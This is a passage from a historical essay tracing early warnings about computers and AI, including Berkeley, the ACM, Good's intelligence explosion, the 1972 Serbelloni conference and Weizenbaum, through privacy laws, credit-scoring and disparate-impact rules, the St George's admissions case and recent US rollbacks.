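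Both were partly right. The reply is a good defense of Wiener's reasoning but not of his dates, since he badly overestimated how quickly machines would leave people with nothing to sell. The low unemployment of 1966 showed that more spending could make up for the jobs lost to machines with narrow abilities. It is less reassuring now, because AI systems in 2026 do a great deal of ordinary mental work.

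### What the inquiries left out

Officials gave some attention to Wiener's concern about the concentration of power. In 1955 Patman's subcommittee asked whether automation would favour large companies over small ones, and found the evidence inconclusive. The Commission warned in 1966 that officials might suppress forecasts for political ends if the government alone produced them. This warning resembles Dubarle's fear of a state that knows more than everyone else. The Commission proposed a body of private citizens to discuss national goals and the likely effects of social change. One commissioner, the electricity executive Philip Sporn, objected that this body would itself be an elite.

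The Commission also discussed unfair hiring but did not connect it to computers. It noticed that employers often used schooling to sort applicants whether or not the job required it, and that racial discrimination kept many people among the last to be hired. It then recommended a national computer system to match workers with jobs. None of its twenty main conclusions addressed what would happen if such a system held a false record or used a biased rule. Congress began hearings on computers and privacy later that year.

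Neither inquiry took up the risk that a machine might pursue the wrong goal too quickly for anyone to stop it, which was outside both assignments. Patman's subcommittee considered military uses of automation only indirectly, because its subject was civilian employment. This excluded the war planning in which Wiener already saw officials trying to apply game theory. Congress asked the later Commission to look only ten years ahead and to concentrate on production, jobs and unmet social needs.

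## Computer scientists debate their responsibility, 1949 to 1985

Computer scientists were the obvious people to warn governments about the dangers that the automation inquiries had left out, but for decades they disagreed about whether they were responsible for how computers were used.

### Berkeley's plan for controlling robots

Edmund Berkeley was an insurance actuary who had worked on a Navy computer at Harvard during the war. In 1947 he helped found the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for people who worked with computers. In 1949 he published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, one of the first popular books about computers, and devoted its last chapter to how society might control them.

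Berkeley argued that even a machine that only produces information needs control, because people build such machines in order to act on the results, as when a guided missile uses a computer to reach its target. He doubted that "robot machines", which both think and act, would become dangerous of their own free will. He was more afraid of antisocial people getting hold of the controls, and of unemployment. He wrote that a businessman would have to ask who would buy his goods if half his customers lost their jobs to robots. "The Triple Revolution" made the same argument to President Johnson fifteen years later.

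Unlike Turing and Wiener, Berkeley proposed institutions. Private companies would own many kinds of robot machine under public regulation, as they already owned railways and banks. The Department of Defense would control guided missiles and automatic guns. An international agency, perhaps part of the United Nations, would inspect the factories that could make such weapons. It would also inspect the problems people solved on large computers, which could help to design weapons of mass destruction. Inventors would share the profits from automation with everyone else, including the people it put out of work. Berkeley also wanted a public body to study the subject, advise on it and exercise some control, similar to the Atomic Energy Commission that Congress had set up in 1946.

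He gave each proposal only a few sentences and admitted that most would work only "if men were reasonable", which he thought they seldom were. Even so, by 1949 someone in the field had published a book suggesting a regulator for thinking machines.

### The ACM's committee of 1958

Berkeley returned to the subject in 1958. *On the Procrustean Bed* (Longo, 2013) describes how he asked readers of his magazine, *Computers and Automation*, what responsibility scientists had for the things they helped to produce. Many replied, but about half of them did not think it was their concern.

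Berkeley answered them with a parable. A stranger offers a locksmith a great deal of money to open a safe, but insists on blindfolding him and won't say who owns it. The locksmith takes the job, reasoning that somebody else will if he refuses. After several years he opens the safe, and later he reads in a newspaper that it held a guidance device for flying weapons, which the stranger is now using to threaten the whole world. Berkeley argued that a locksmith has a duty to find out whether a customer has a right to open the safe, and that the scientists who designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles had the same duty. The comparison is less convincing than he thought, because those scientists generally knew who their customer was and believed their government was entitled to the weapons.

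In June 1958 Berkeley asked the ACM to set up a committee on the social responsibilities of computer people. Its chairman, Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania, warned that many ACM members did government work, and personally thought the society's function was purely scientific. Arvid Jacobson, a mathematician, put national defence ahead of Berkeley's internationalism. The fourth member, Mel Shader, worked for IBM.

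They nevertheless agreed in November on a report stating that computer people could not rightly ignore their social responsibilities or hand them to someone else, and that they should help to prevent harmful uses of computers. As an example, the committee quoted W. J. Pickering, the head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He expected that a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer would make the decision to destroy an enemy country, and that anyone who asked to check the calculations would already be too late. Wiener published a similar argument about speed in *Science* eighteen months later, so the ACM's leaders encountered the argument before most scientists did.

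The committee asked only for publication, discussion and forums at ACM meetings. In December the ACM's council put off a decision, saying it had not had time to study the report. In March 1959 it accepted the report and kept the committee "on a stand-by basis".

### Codes of conduct and a walk-out

The first US federal prosecution for a computer crime came in 1966, according to a 1974 newspaper article, *Criminals con the computer*. A 21-year-old programmer had altered a bank's program, which processed cheques and picked out overdrawn accounts, so that it ignored his own account when it was overdrawn. The alteration was very hard to find, even for a trained specialist.

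Donn Parker had begun to collect examples of this kind. He was then a manager at the computer company Control Data, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Donn B. Parker*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* (2001) quotes him as saying that when people entered the computer centre "they left their ethics at the door". On 11 November 1966 the ACM's council adopted Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing, which Parker explained to members in *Rules of Ethics in Information Processing* (1968). He cited a Minneapolis newspaper report from October 1966 about a computer expert accused of fixing his bank balance, which was almost certainly the same case. He also cited a stand that the ACM's Washington chapter had taken on a proposed National Data Bank, and a senator's praise, given by 1967, for the society's work on ethics.

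The ACM adopted a fuller code in 1972 and replaced it in 1992 and 2018. Electrical engineers had adopted their first principles of conduct in 1912. But Müller points out that the American electrical and telephone industries had won an exemption from the rule that engineers must hold a licence, and suggests this may have influenced computer science. A programmer expelled from the ACM could keep working, whereas a doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise.

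A code of conduct is also better suited to dealing with dishonest programmers than to answering Berkeley's complaint, which was about honest people doing legal work. Berkeley repeated the complaint in August 1972 at the ACM's 25th anniversary dinner, where he was a guest of honour. He said that anyone helping the military to use computers should resign, and called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that the ACM had no committees investigating whether computer applications were good or evil. When he attacked the manufacturer Honeywell by name for designing antipersonnel bombs, the computer pioneer Grace Hopper, who had worked with him at Harvard during the war, led several prominent members out of the room. Longo reports that the ACM never referred to the speech in public. Berkeley returned to the subject in "The Social Responsibilities of Computer People", an article in his renamed magazine,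 Computers and People (1976).

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Berkeley and Parker were concerned with how people might use computers. In a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, considered what the machines themselves might do to people.

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could. The new machine could design a better one still, and so on, in a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

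Good's argument partly fills the gap in Turing's 1951 talk by explaining how machines might pull far ahead of people soon after catching up with them. It assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If every step took ten times as much work as the last, progress would slow down even with cleverer designers. Good also left the machine to solve the problem of control, which it would do only if people already had enough control to make it co-operate.

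Good thought that somebody would probably build such a machine before the end of the century, and that human survival depended on building one early. An official who believed him would have had more reason to fund the research than to restrict it. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, notes that Good mentioned ethical problems, including the possible redundancy of the human race, but spent most of the paper on theories that might help researchers build the machine.

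### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie, Good's closest friend at Bletchley Park, later became a geneticist and then directed a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh. In 1970 he began asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a conference on the social responsibility of people in his field. It took place from 11 to 15 June 1972 at the foundation's Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Powell reconstructed the conference from the foundation's archive and Michie's papers.

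Ten men took part. Five came from universities: Michie, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, and John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came. Her husband insisted she was a genuine member of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives. Olson thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

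The reading list was almost as narrow. Michie chose Good's paper, two technical papers that did not mention society, and a recent article by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who objected to relying on computer scientists to protect everyone else from computers. Powell points out that Michie could also have chosen Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*.

The main background paper was by Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had helped Michie found the Edinburgh department and then left. Gregory warned that a technology's most important effects can start from something nobody notices. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents became ill. He also imagined a machine that acted as a judge, and argued that measuring its results could not settle whether to use it, because that was a moral question.

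Michie preferred measurement and gave everyone two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. In it he asked when machines would approach the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years. He also asked whether human culture would wither, improve or stay the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". He later gave the same survey to 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results.

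Green's outline of the discussions lists these risks, among others:

- People might lose their freedom as machines took over decisions.
- People might lose control of systems too complex for them to understand.
- Automatic networks that ran cities might disregard human values.
- Political megalomaniacs might use the machines.
- Democratic governments might become tyrannical by using better methods of detecting, persuading and coercing people.
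- Countries might compete ruthlessly in machine intelligence.

Berkeley and Wiener would have recognised most of this list. The group could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computers and form "mixed societies".

Some of the proposed remedies required government action. To stop a megalomaniac, the state might monitor large databases, control access to them and identify the critical points in society where it should keep watch. For systems too complex to understand, the group proposed more research on programs that could understand other programs. That November, Michie recommended both programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems and procedures for auditing computer programs. An independent auditor would examine a program much as an accountant examines a company's books, and could have helped the bank in the 1966 fraud.

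All ten men signed a conclusion and recommended no action. They agreed that computer science and automation were already having increasingly important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree.

### Was 1972 too early?

The best-known statement of this attitude is the remark that it was "too early to speculate". In a 2016 book, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden attributed it to McCarthy as his reason for refusing to attend. Powell shows that he did attend, so Boden's account is weak evidence of what he said. McCarthy's planned speech is better evidence of his view. He expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they could in 1972, so he saw an advantage in waiting for it. Balfour also wrote that he was unsure the time was right.

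Powell calls it disingenuous to claim that it was too early. The group had just spent days speculating, with a questionnaire that looked fifty years ahead, and McCarthy's reason for waiting was a confident speculation about what AI would achieve. The researchers also had funding to protect. The British government had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. In his report, submitted in 1972 and published the following year, he recommended moving funds from building robots to biomedical and industrial uses. He was especially critical of Michie's work.

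In April 1971 Michie planned to discuss only threats, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellect. By the time of the meeting he had replaced "social responsibility" in the title with "social implications", and Green's outline contained roughly as many benefits as risks. One benefit was an "overwhelming" contribution to scientific understanding. Powell suggests that the Lighthill report, which Michie knew was coming when he set the final agenda, may have caused this change. The timing fits, but she doesn't claim to have proved it, and a conference on social implications would be expected to cover benefits as well as harms.

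There is a good case that the group's judgement was fair. A person can sensibly list dangers before knowing enough to write rules against them. No machine in 1972 had anything like human intelligence, so a regulator would have had nothing to inspect. Powell herself notes that many of the predicted harms came from neural networks, which the group had not considered. Rules written for the programs of 1972, which worked with symbols and logic, might not have covered these later systems at all.

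This defence applies to thinking machines but not to ordinary computers. Large databases already existed, and so did programs that an auditor could check. The group acknowledged in its conclusion that computing and automation were having social consequences. By making action wait for machine intelligence, the signatories postponed remedies that did not depend on it. "Disingenuous" still seems too strong for all of them. McCarthy was probably sincere, since he had long believed in what AI could do. Michie had the most to fear from Lighthill, but he also worked hardest to keep the discussion going.

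### Michie's attempts to continue

In 1973 Michie asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour had told him that the others showed little support for the idea. He tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh on the philosophy and social implications of machine intelligence.

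As his colleagues lost interest, Michie looked outside the field. He invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian, to Spetsai and had him in mind to write a possible book. He also invited Shirley Williams, who became a British cabinet minister in 1974 and later joined the board of an AI laboratory Michie set up in Glasgow. The conference never took place. If it had, a minister might have heard the Serbelloni list of risks from the people who wrote it.

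### Weizenbaum and his critics

Joseph Weizenbaum was already well known for ELIZA, a program he wrote at MIT in the early 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for patterns in what a person typed and rearranged the words into a reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that he wanted to study how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation with a machine, not to build a talking companion. In 1965 Weizenbaum apparently sent Berkeley an example of the strong emotional responses the program could provoke, according to Roach (2024), in *Edmund Berkeley (1909-1988)*.

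In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that some work should stay with people even if a computer could do it. He distinguished calculation from judgement, which he thought depended on having lived a human life. A program might produce the same sentence as a judge, or the same advice as a therapist, without understanding what it was like to receive it. He also warned about programs so large that nobody understood them any more, and rejected the excuse that technical progress was inevitable. He accused leading researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", of failing to ask what their work did to humanity. (He had also served on a US government committee on computer records.)

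In a review, McCarthy called the book moralistic and incoherent. He thought it would be moral to use a computer as a psychotherapist if it cured people, though he did not believe computers were capable of it. Michie, who had put Weizenbaum's earlier article on the Serbelloni reading list, accused him of "demagogy" and argued that science was, on balance, a force for good.

McCarthy's answer works best for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better. It is weaker for the courts. Even if a program and a judge would make equally good sentencing decisions on average, a prisoner may still want reasons, and a person who has to answer for them. Gregory made a similar point in 1971, and it holds even if the machine gets better results. But Weizenbaum did not say precisely which decisions must stay with people, and a legislature would have needed to know.

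Powell argues that Weizenbaum and the Serbelloni group agreed on more than their quarrel suggests. Both worried about side effects, programs that nobody could understand, and what computers would do to people's view of themselves. They differed mainly over whether more AI research would help. It is therefore misleading to picture Weizenbaum as a lone critic facing a complacent profession, although he was much more willing than the others to tell colleagues to leave some projects alone.

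### Maner, Moor and the policy vacuum

Weizenbaum's book, courses and speeches inspired many later projects in computer ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics*. Walter Maner, who named the field, defined it as the study of ethical problems that computers aggravate, transform or create. The bank programmer's fraud would count as a transformed problem, since it was an old crime hidden in a new way, inside the bank's own program.

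Maner taught an experimental course at Old Dominion University and ran workshops at conferences of philosophers and computer scientists. In 1978 he published a *Starter Kit in Computer Ethics* at his own expense, with teaching materials for other universities. The subject now reached students as well as working programmers. Maner later argued in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* that computer ethics needed its own subject matter and could not survive merely as a way to improve students' morals.

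James Moor of Dartmouth College proposed a subject matter for computer ethics in his article *What Is Computer Ethics?* (Moor, 1985). He argued that computers can do almost any task that people can break down into inputs, outputs and logical steps. They therefore keep giving people new things to do and creating policy vacuums, where no existing rule fits the new action. Moor thought computer ethics should work out what the policy should be and justify it.

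This is harder than writing a missing rule, because people may not know what they are making a rule about. Moor gave the example of protecting computer programs from copying. A program might be the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects, a process, which patents protect, or an idea that nobody can own. Lawmakers had to settle what a program was before they could decide who was allowed to copy it. Officials also can't respond to a bias that nobody has noticed. Moor pointed out that most of what a computer does is invisible, so programmers can build their own values into a program without its users, or even the programmers themselves, realizing it.

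Moor had come across a vacuum himself in the early 1970s, while writing logic programs for students on Dartmouth's only mainframe. He realised that he could watch and record what they were doing without their knowledge, he recalled in an interview for *Making A Difference Award (2003)*, published by SIGCAS, the ACM's group on computers and society. A teacher watching a student work on paper would usually have had to stand where the student could see him. Moor asked the college to require a warning whenever a program saved information about its users. The college agreed, and this requirement began its first detailed code of computer ethics. One request was enough, but Dartmouth had only one computer to make rules for, and Moor himself was the person who could have abused it.

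## The first laws on computer records and automated decisions, 1966 to 1995

When Moor described policy vacuums in 1985, legislators had been making rules about computers for fifteen years. They started with the files that organisations kept on people, and a few years later began to regulate the decisions based on them.

### The National Data Center

In the early 1960s, American social scientists wanted better access to government statistics. A committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles found that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 30,000 computer tapes and 100 million punched cards. In April 1965 the committee recommended a national data center that would preserve the data and open it to researchers (Kraus 2013, *Statistical Déjà Vu*).

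The Bureau of the Budget asked a consultant, Edgar Dunn, to study the plan for a federal data center. Dunn thought that being able to connect the records on the tapes mattered more than storing the tapes in one place. An economist who wants to know whether training raises wages, for example, has to match each person's training record to their tax record, using a name, a number or some other identifier. Anyone who can match two records can go on to assemble a dossier, so matching made the plan both useful for research and dangerous to privacy. Dunn estimated that the government could start with about 9,000 tapes for roughly $260,000. More than half of the tapes would come from the tax authorities, according to Chartrand's Library of Congress study, *The Federal Data Center* (1968).

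A House subcommittee on invasion of privacy held hearings from 26 to 28 July 1966. Its chairman, Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey, said that storing and regrouping personal information struck at the idea of "forgive and forget", because "the computer neither forgives nor forgets". *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) quotes his opening words and counts four congressional hearings on the subject in 1966 and 1967. *Time* reported that Gallagher and others saw the center as a "computerized fact vampire". Nobody had proposed a bank of personal files, but many people regarded the center as a first step towards one.

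Paul Baran, a computer researcher at the Rand Corporation, a research organisation in California, warned about linked computer files at a computing conference in late 1965. He later told the subcommittee that people who worked with shared computers would have to take responsibility themselves if the industry wanted to avoid outside regulation. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a post on a blog about the history of computer security, quotes his remarks to the subcommittee.

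In October 1966 a task force under the economist Carl Kaysen tried to rescue the plan. Its members agreed that nobody should be able to use the government's statistics in a way that violated anyone's privacy, but Gallagher told the House that their report was not an acceptable basis for a data center. Another congressman, Jackson Betts of Ohio, argued that legal safeguards would not stop an autocratic government from using the center to persecute its critics. According to Chartrand, the question was still open in June 1968. The government never built the center.

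### Two laws in October 1970

Lauer argues in *Database Panic* that the hearings' more startling discovery was how much private credit bureaus already knew about Americans. These companies collected information about people's debts and habits and sold it to lenders, insurers and employers. In the mid-1960s they were moving their files onto computers.

Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which President Richard Nixon signed on 26 October 1970. People could find out the substance of what a bureau had on file about them and dispute it, and the bureau had to delete anything it could not verify. A lender who refused someone because of a bureau's report had to say so and name the bureau. The Act also addressed Gallagher's complaint that computers do not forget, by barring bureaus from reporting most unfavourable information after seven years, or fourteen for bankruptcies. But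 it did not govern how lenders weighed the information, so they could still apply any formula they liked to an accurate report.

The German state of Hesse had passed a data protection law 19 days earlier, on 7 October 1970. It is generally considered the first in the world and applied to the state's own authorities, which had recently set up a central computing service. The law required them to protect computer records from unauthorised access, gave people a right to have false entries corrected and created an independent commissioner to hear complaints. It is the better choice for the first binding rule on computer records, because it was written for machine processing, while the American Act covered paper files equally. Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973.

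Hesse's commissioner also had to watch whether computers shifted power between the state's parliament and its government, or between the state and local councils. A government with its own data bank could easily know more than the parliament that was supposed to supervise it, so the law also gave the parliament a right to information from the state's computers. Of all these laws, Hesse's, passed 22 years after Dubarle's review, came closest to addressing his fear of a state that is the best-informed player in every game.

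### Researchers on a government committee

In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), set up a committee to study computer files on people. Its 25 members included state legislators, managers, lawyers and a union official. Frances Grommers, a physician, chaired it until January 1973, when Willis Ware, a computer scientist at Rand, took over. HEW published the committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, in 1973. It lists Joseph Weizenbaum as a member. Computer researchers were therefore helping to write policy three years before Weizenbaum published his attack on his own profession.

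The HEW committee first met in the spring of 1972, shortly before Michie's group at Villa Serbelloni decided that machine intelligence needed more time. The committee had an easier subject because it could examine systems already in use, but most of its members probably felt no urgency at first. Some trusted better access controls to prevent problems, and others were enthusiastic about large data networks. They changed their minds as they heard from more than 100 witnesses. The committee concluded that it was becoming much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems.

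The 1973 US government report *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice with five principles. If a welfare office's computer wrongly listed a woman as owning a second house, two of those principles would give her a way to find out what the record said and correct it.

1. The office may not keep the system's existence secret, so she can learn that there is a file.
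2. She can find out what the file contains and how the office uses it.
3. She can stop the office from passing on information for a new purpose without her consent.
4. She can have the entry about the house corrected.
5. The office has to make sure that its data are reliable enough for their intended use and guard against misuse.

The committee wanted the code to cover every automated system of personal data, public or private, with criminal penalties for violations. Ware (1973) presented the proposal to a wider audience in a paper also called *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*.

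Congress adopted some of the committee's principles in the Privacy Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 31 December 1974, less than five months after the Watergate scandal forced Nixon to resign. The Act gave people a right to see and correct their federal records, and required agencies to publish notices of the systems they kept. It did not cover most private companies, and it weakened the third principle by letting agencies share records for a "routine use" that they had announced in advance. Kraus treats the Act as the culmination of wider alarm about privacy, including alarm about the data center. Watergate probably did more to get the Act passed when it did, but the committee had already written principles that Congress could use.

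All five principles concern records, so they would not help the woman much if her file were accurate but the office's program applied an unfair rule to it.

### A statistical standard for credit scores

Lenders were among the first to make decisions about people by formula, using credit scoring systems that awarded points for facts such as how long an applicant had held a job.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 28 October 1974 banned discrimination in lending by sex or marital status. In March 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Age helps to predict repayment, so Congress still let lenders use it in a scoring system that was "demonstrably and statistically sound". It left the Federal Reserve Board to define that phrase in Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act.

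Under Regulation B, a lender must build its credit-scoring system by comparing applicants who proved creditworthy with applicants who did not, all from a reasonably recent period. The lender must test the system by accepted statistical methods and retest it from time to time. Applicants aged 62 or over may not receive fewer points for their age than the most favoured younger group. If a system gives 5 points to people under 30 and 12 to people from 30 to 61, it must give at least 12 to a 70-year-old, regardless of the lender's data.

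A refused applicant is also entitled to specific reasons. The lender has to identify what lowered the score, such as too little time in the present job, and cannot say only that the score was too low.

These rules were in force by 1977, so they were arguably the first on algorithmic decisions. However, Congress was regulating the formula, regardless of whether a computer or a clerk applied it. The first rule specifically about decisions made by computers came from France in 1978.

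### The four-fifths rule

Regulation B also included an "effects test", which the Board borrowed from employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work. The Duke Power Company in North Carolina required everyone seeking its better jobs to have a high-school diploma or passing scores on general tests. Statewide, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Title VII forbids such a requirement if it excludes Black applicants and the employer can't show that it relates to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact.

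The doctrine suits algorithms well because a program has no motives to prove. But someone has to decide how large a difference in outcomes is worth investigating. Four federal agencies set a threshold in August 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they generally treated the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

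If an employer hires 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's hiring rate is about 67% of the men's. That is below the 80% threshold, so there is evidence of adverse impact. The employer would have needed to hire at least 48 women to reach the threshold.

An employer with this result must justify the procedure, for example by showing that people who score well on a hiring test later do the job better. The employer should also consider whether another procedure would work equally well and exclude fewer women. The result does not prove that the employer broke the law.

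The rule is easy to apply but crude. Hiring 3 of 5 men and 2 of 5 women gives the same 67%, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result. With 10,000 applicants in each group, hiring rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 90%, which passes comfortably, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap. The Guidelines allowed for both problems by telling agencies to be cautious with small numbers and to consider statistical significance. They were guidance rather than a statute, and they applied to interviews and paper tests as well as to computers.

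### Article 2 of the French law

A dispute like the one over the data center began in France in March 1974, when *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a government project to connect official files through each person's national identification number. After an outcry, the government appointed a commission, and parliament passed a law on computing, files and freedoms on 6 January 1978.

Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human behaviour, such as a burglar's sentence, on automated processing that produced a personality profile. Public authorities and private organisations, such as banks, could use a profile in such decisions, but not as their only basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated results that were used against them.

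The French parliament had separated human from machine judgement roughly as Weizenbaum wanted. The rule was strict for courts but easy to evade elsewhere. An official who approved every result on the screen could claim that the computer was not the sole basis for a decision, and an applicant would have trouble proving otherwise.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

Britain had no such rule when St George's, a London medical school, automated part of its admissions. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wanted to save his colleagues work and make their choices more consistent. He analysed how they had graded past applicants and wrote a program to imitate them. He adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British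 Medical Journal.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It then worsened the scores of women and people with non-European-sounding names. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed out on an interview because of their sex or origin.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, came across the program by chance in November 1986. In *A Racist Episode*, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an open door while an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19, low enough for an interview. When Evans changed the entry to a non-white woman, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. Evans had raised the problem in 1984, but his manager told him to keep it confidential. When Collier told Franglen that the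 program was illegal, Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke informed the Commission for Racial Equality, the body that enforced the Race Relations Act of 1976. In February 1988 the Commission found that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. It did not issue a formal notice against the school, which had co-operated and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The Commission recommended that everyone who uses a selection program should find out what it contains.

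The editorial stressed that the program added no new bias and merely reflected the panel's. That is true, but it also shows what was wrong with the design. Franglen measured success by agreement with the people whose judgement was in question, so the better his program worked, the more faithfully it reproduced their prejudice. Regulation B would not have accepted a credit score built like this, because a lender had to compare applicants by how they turned out, not by what loan officers had thought of them. (Outcomes have a gap of their own, since a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

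The program also made the discrimination easier to prove, because an investigator could run it again on the same candidate, entered as a white man. The old panel could not have repeated its decision this way, since its members would have remembered the first attempt. Total student numbers would have been little help to an investigator. St George's had a better record than most London schools, with 12% of its students having non-European names, against 5% at Westminster. The national application form did not record race, so nobody could calculate the selection rates by race that a four-fifths test requires.

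In this case an older law filled most of the gap, but discovering what the program was doing still took at least four years.

### Article 15 of the European directive

On 24 October 1995 the European Union adopted a data protection directive that extended a rule like the French one to all its members. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate such things as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Article 12 added a right to learn the logic behind such decisions.

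There were two broad exceptions. An automated decision was allowed in connection with a contract if the person got what they asked for, or had a suitable safeguard such as a chance to put their point of view. It was also allowed if a national law authorised it and protected the person's interests. A bank could therefore still refuse a loan by computer if the customer could ask for a hearing.

Article 15 would probably have covered St George's, which could refuse an applicant an interview on the basis of a score alone. But a school could have avoided the article by asking a lecturer to review the list of rejections. Member states had three years to put the directive into their own laws, and the EU replaced it with a regulation in 2016.

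### The missing link to Wiener and Turing

No good evidence connects Wiener or Turing to the wording of any of these laws. The HEW committee's preface acknowledges recent reports from Canada, Sweden and the US National Academy of Sciences, but not Wiener or Turing. Weizenbaum is the most likely link, since he quoted Wiener's 1960 article in his 1976 book, but he was one of the committee's 25 members, and its five principles do not depend on anything Wiener wrote. In West Germany, the legal scholar Wilhelm Steinmüller and his colleagues used concepts from cybernetics, the field Wiener named, in a 1971 study for the federal interior ministry. The study did not draw on Wiener's warnings, however, and it came after Hesse's law.

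When the European Commission explained its 1992 draft of the directive, it worried that officials might give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and abandon their own responsibility. Wiener had said much the same about gadget worshippers in 1964. But the Commission could easily have reached the idea on its own by watching officials use computers.

The delay is much shorter when measured from warnings about computer files. Baran spoke about linked records in late 1965, Congress held hearings within a year, and Hesse passed its law within five. An earlier warning would lengthen these intervals, but probably not to decades, because few organisations had large computer files before the 1960s. On automated decisions, France legislated about six years after Gregory's 1971 paper on the machine judge. Legislators did not need Wiener to point out harms that they could picture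 happening to their own constituents, and they acted on those harms fairly quickly.

### The American rules after 2025

The American rules on outcomes have since been weakened. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and federal agencies enforced it for decades under administrations of both parties. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

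That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers Regulation B, proposed deleting the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups, but it keeps the statistical standard for scoring systems and the duty to give reasons. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, thought it unclear whether courts would accept the Bureau's reading of the Act, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

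The hiring guidelines are weaker still. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former officials replied that the Supreme Court had enforced the ban on disparate impact for years without finding such a conflict. The government's personnel office removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, planned to rescind its part in November, effective January 2027. It had apparently not published a final rule by early December.

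A rejected applicant can still sue a private employer over disparate impact, because an agency's opinion does not repeal a statute or overrule *Griggs*. A court can also still use the four-fifths calculation as evidence. But the applicant will probably have to sue without the federal government's help, and will need data on other applicants that only the employer has.

A program like the one at St George's would remain illegal in the United States, because it treated people worse for their sex and apparent race. Without a rule against discriminatory effects, it is much harder to challenge in court a program that has no record of race but has learned to mark down people from a postcode where most residents are Black.

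## Algorithmic bias becomes a subject of policy, 1996 to 2026

### Three sources of bias

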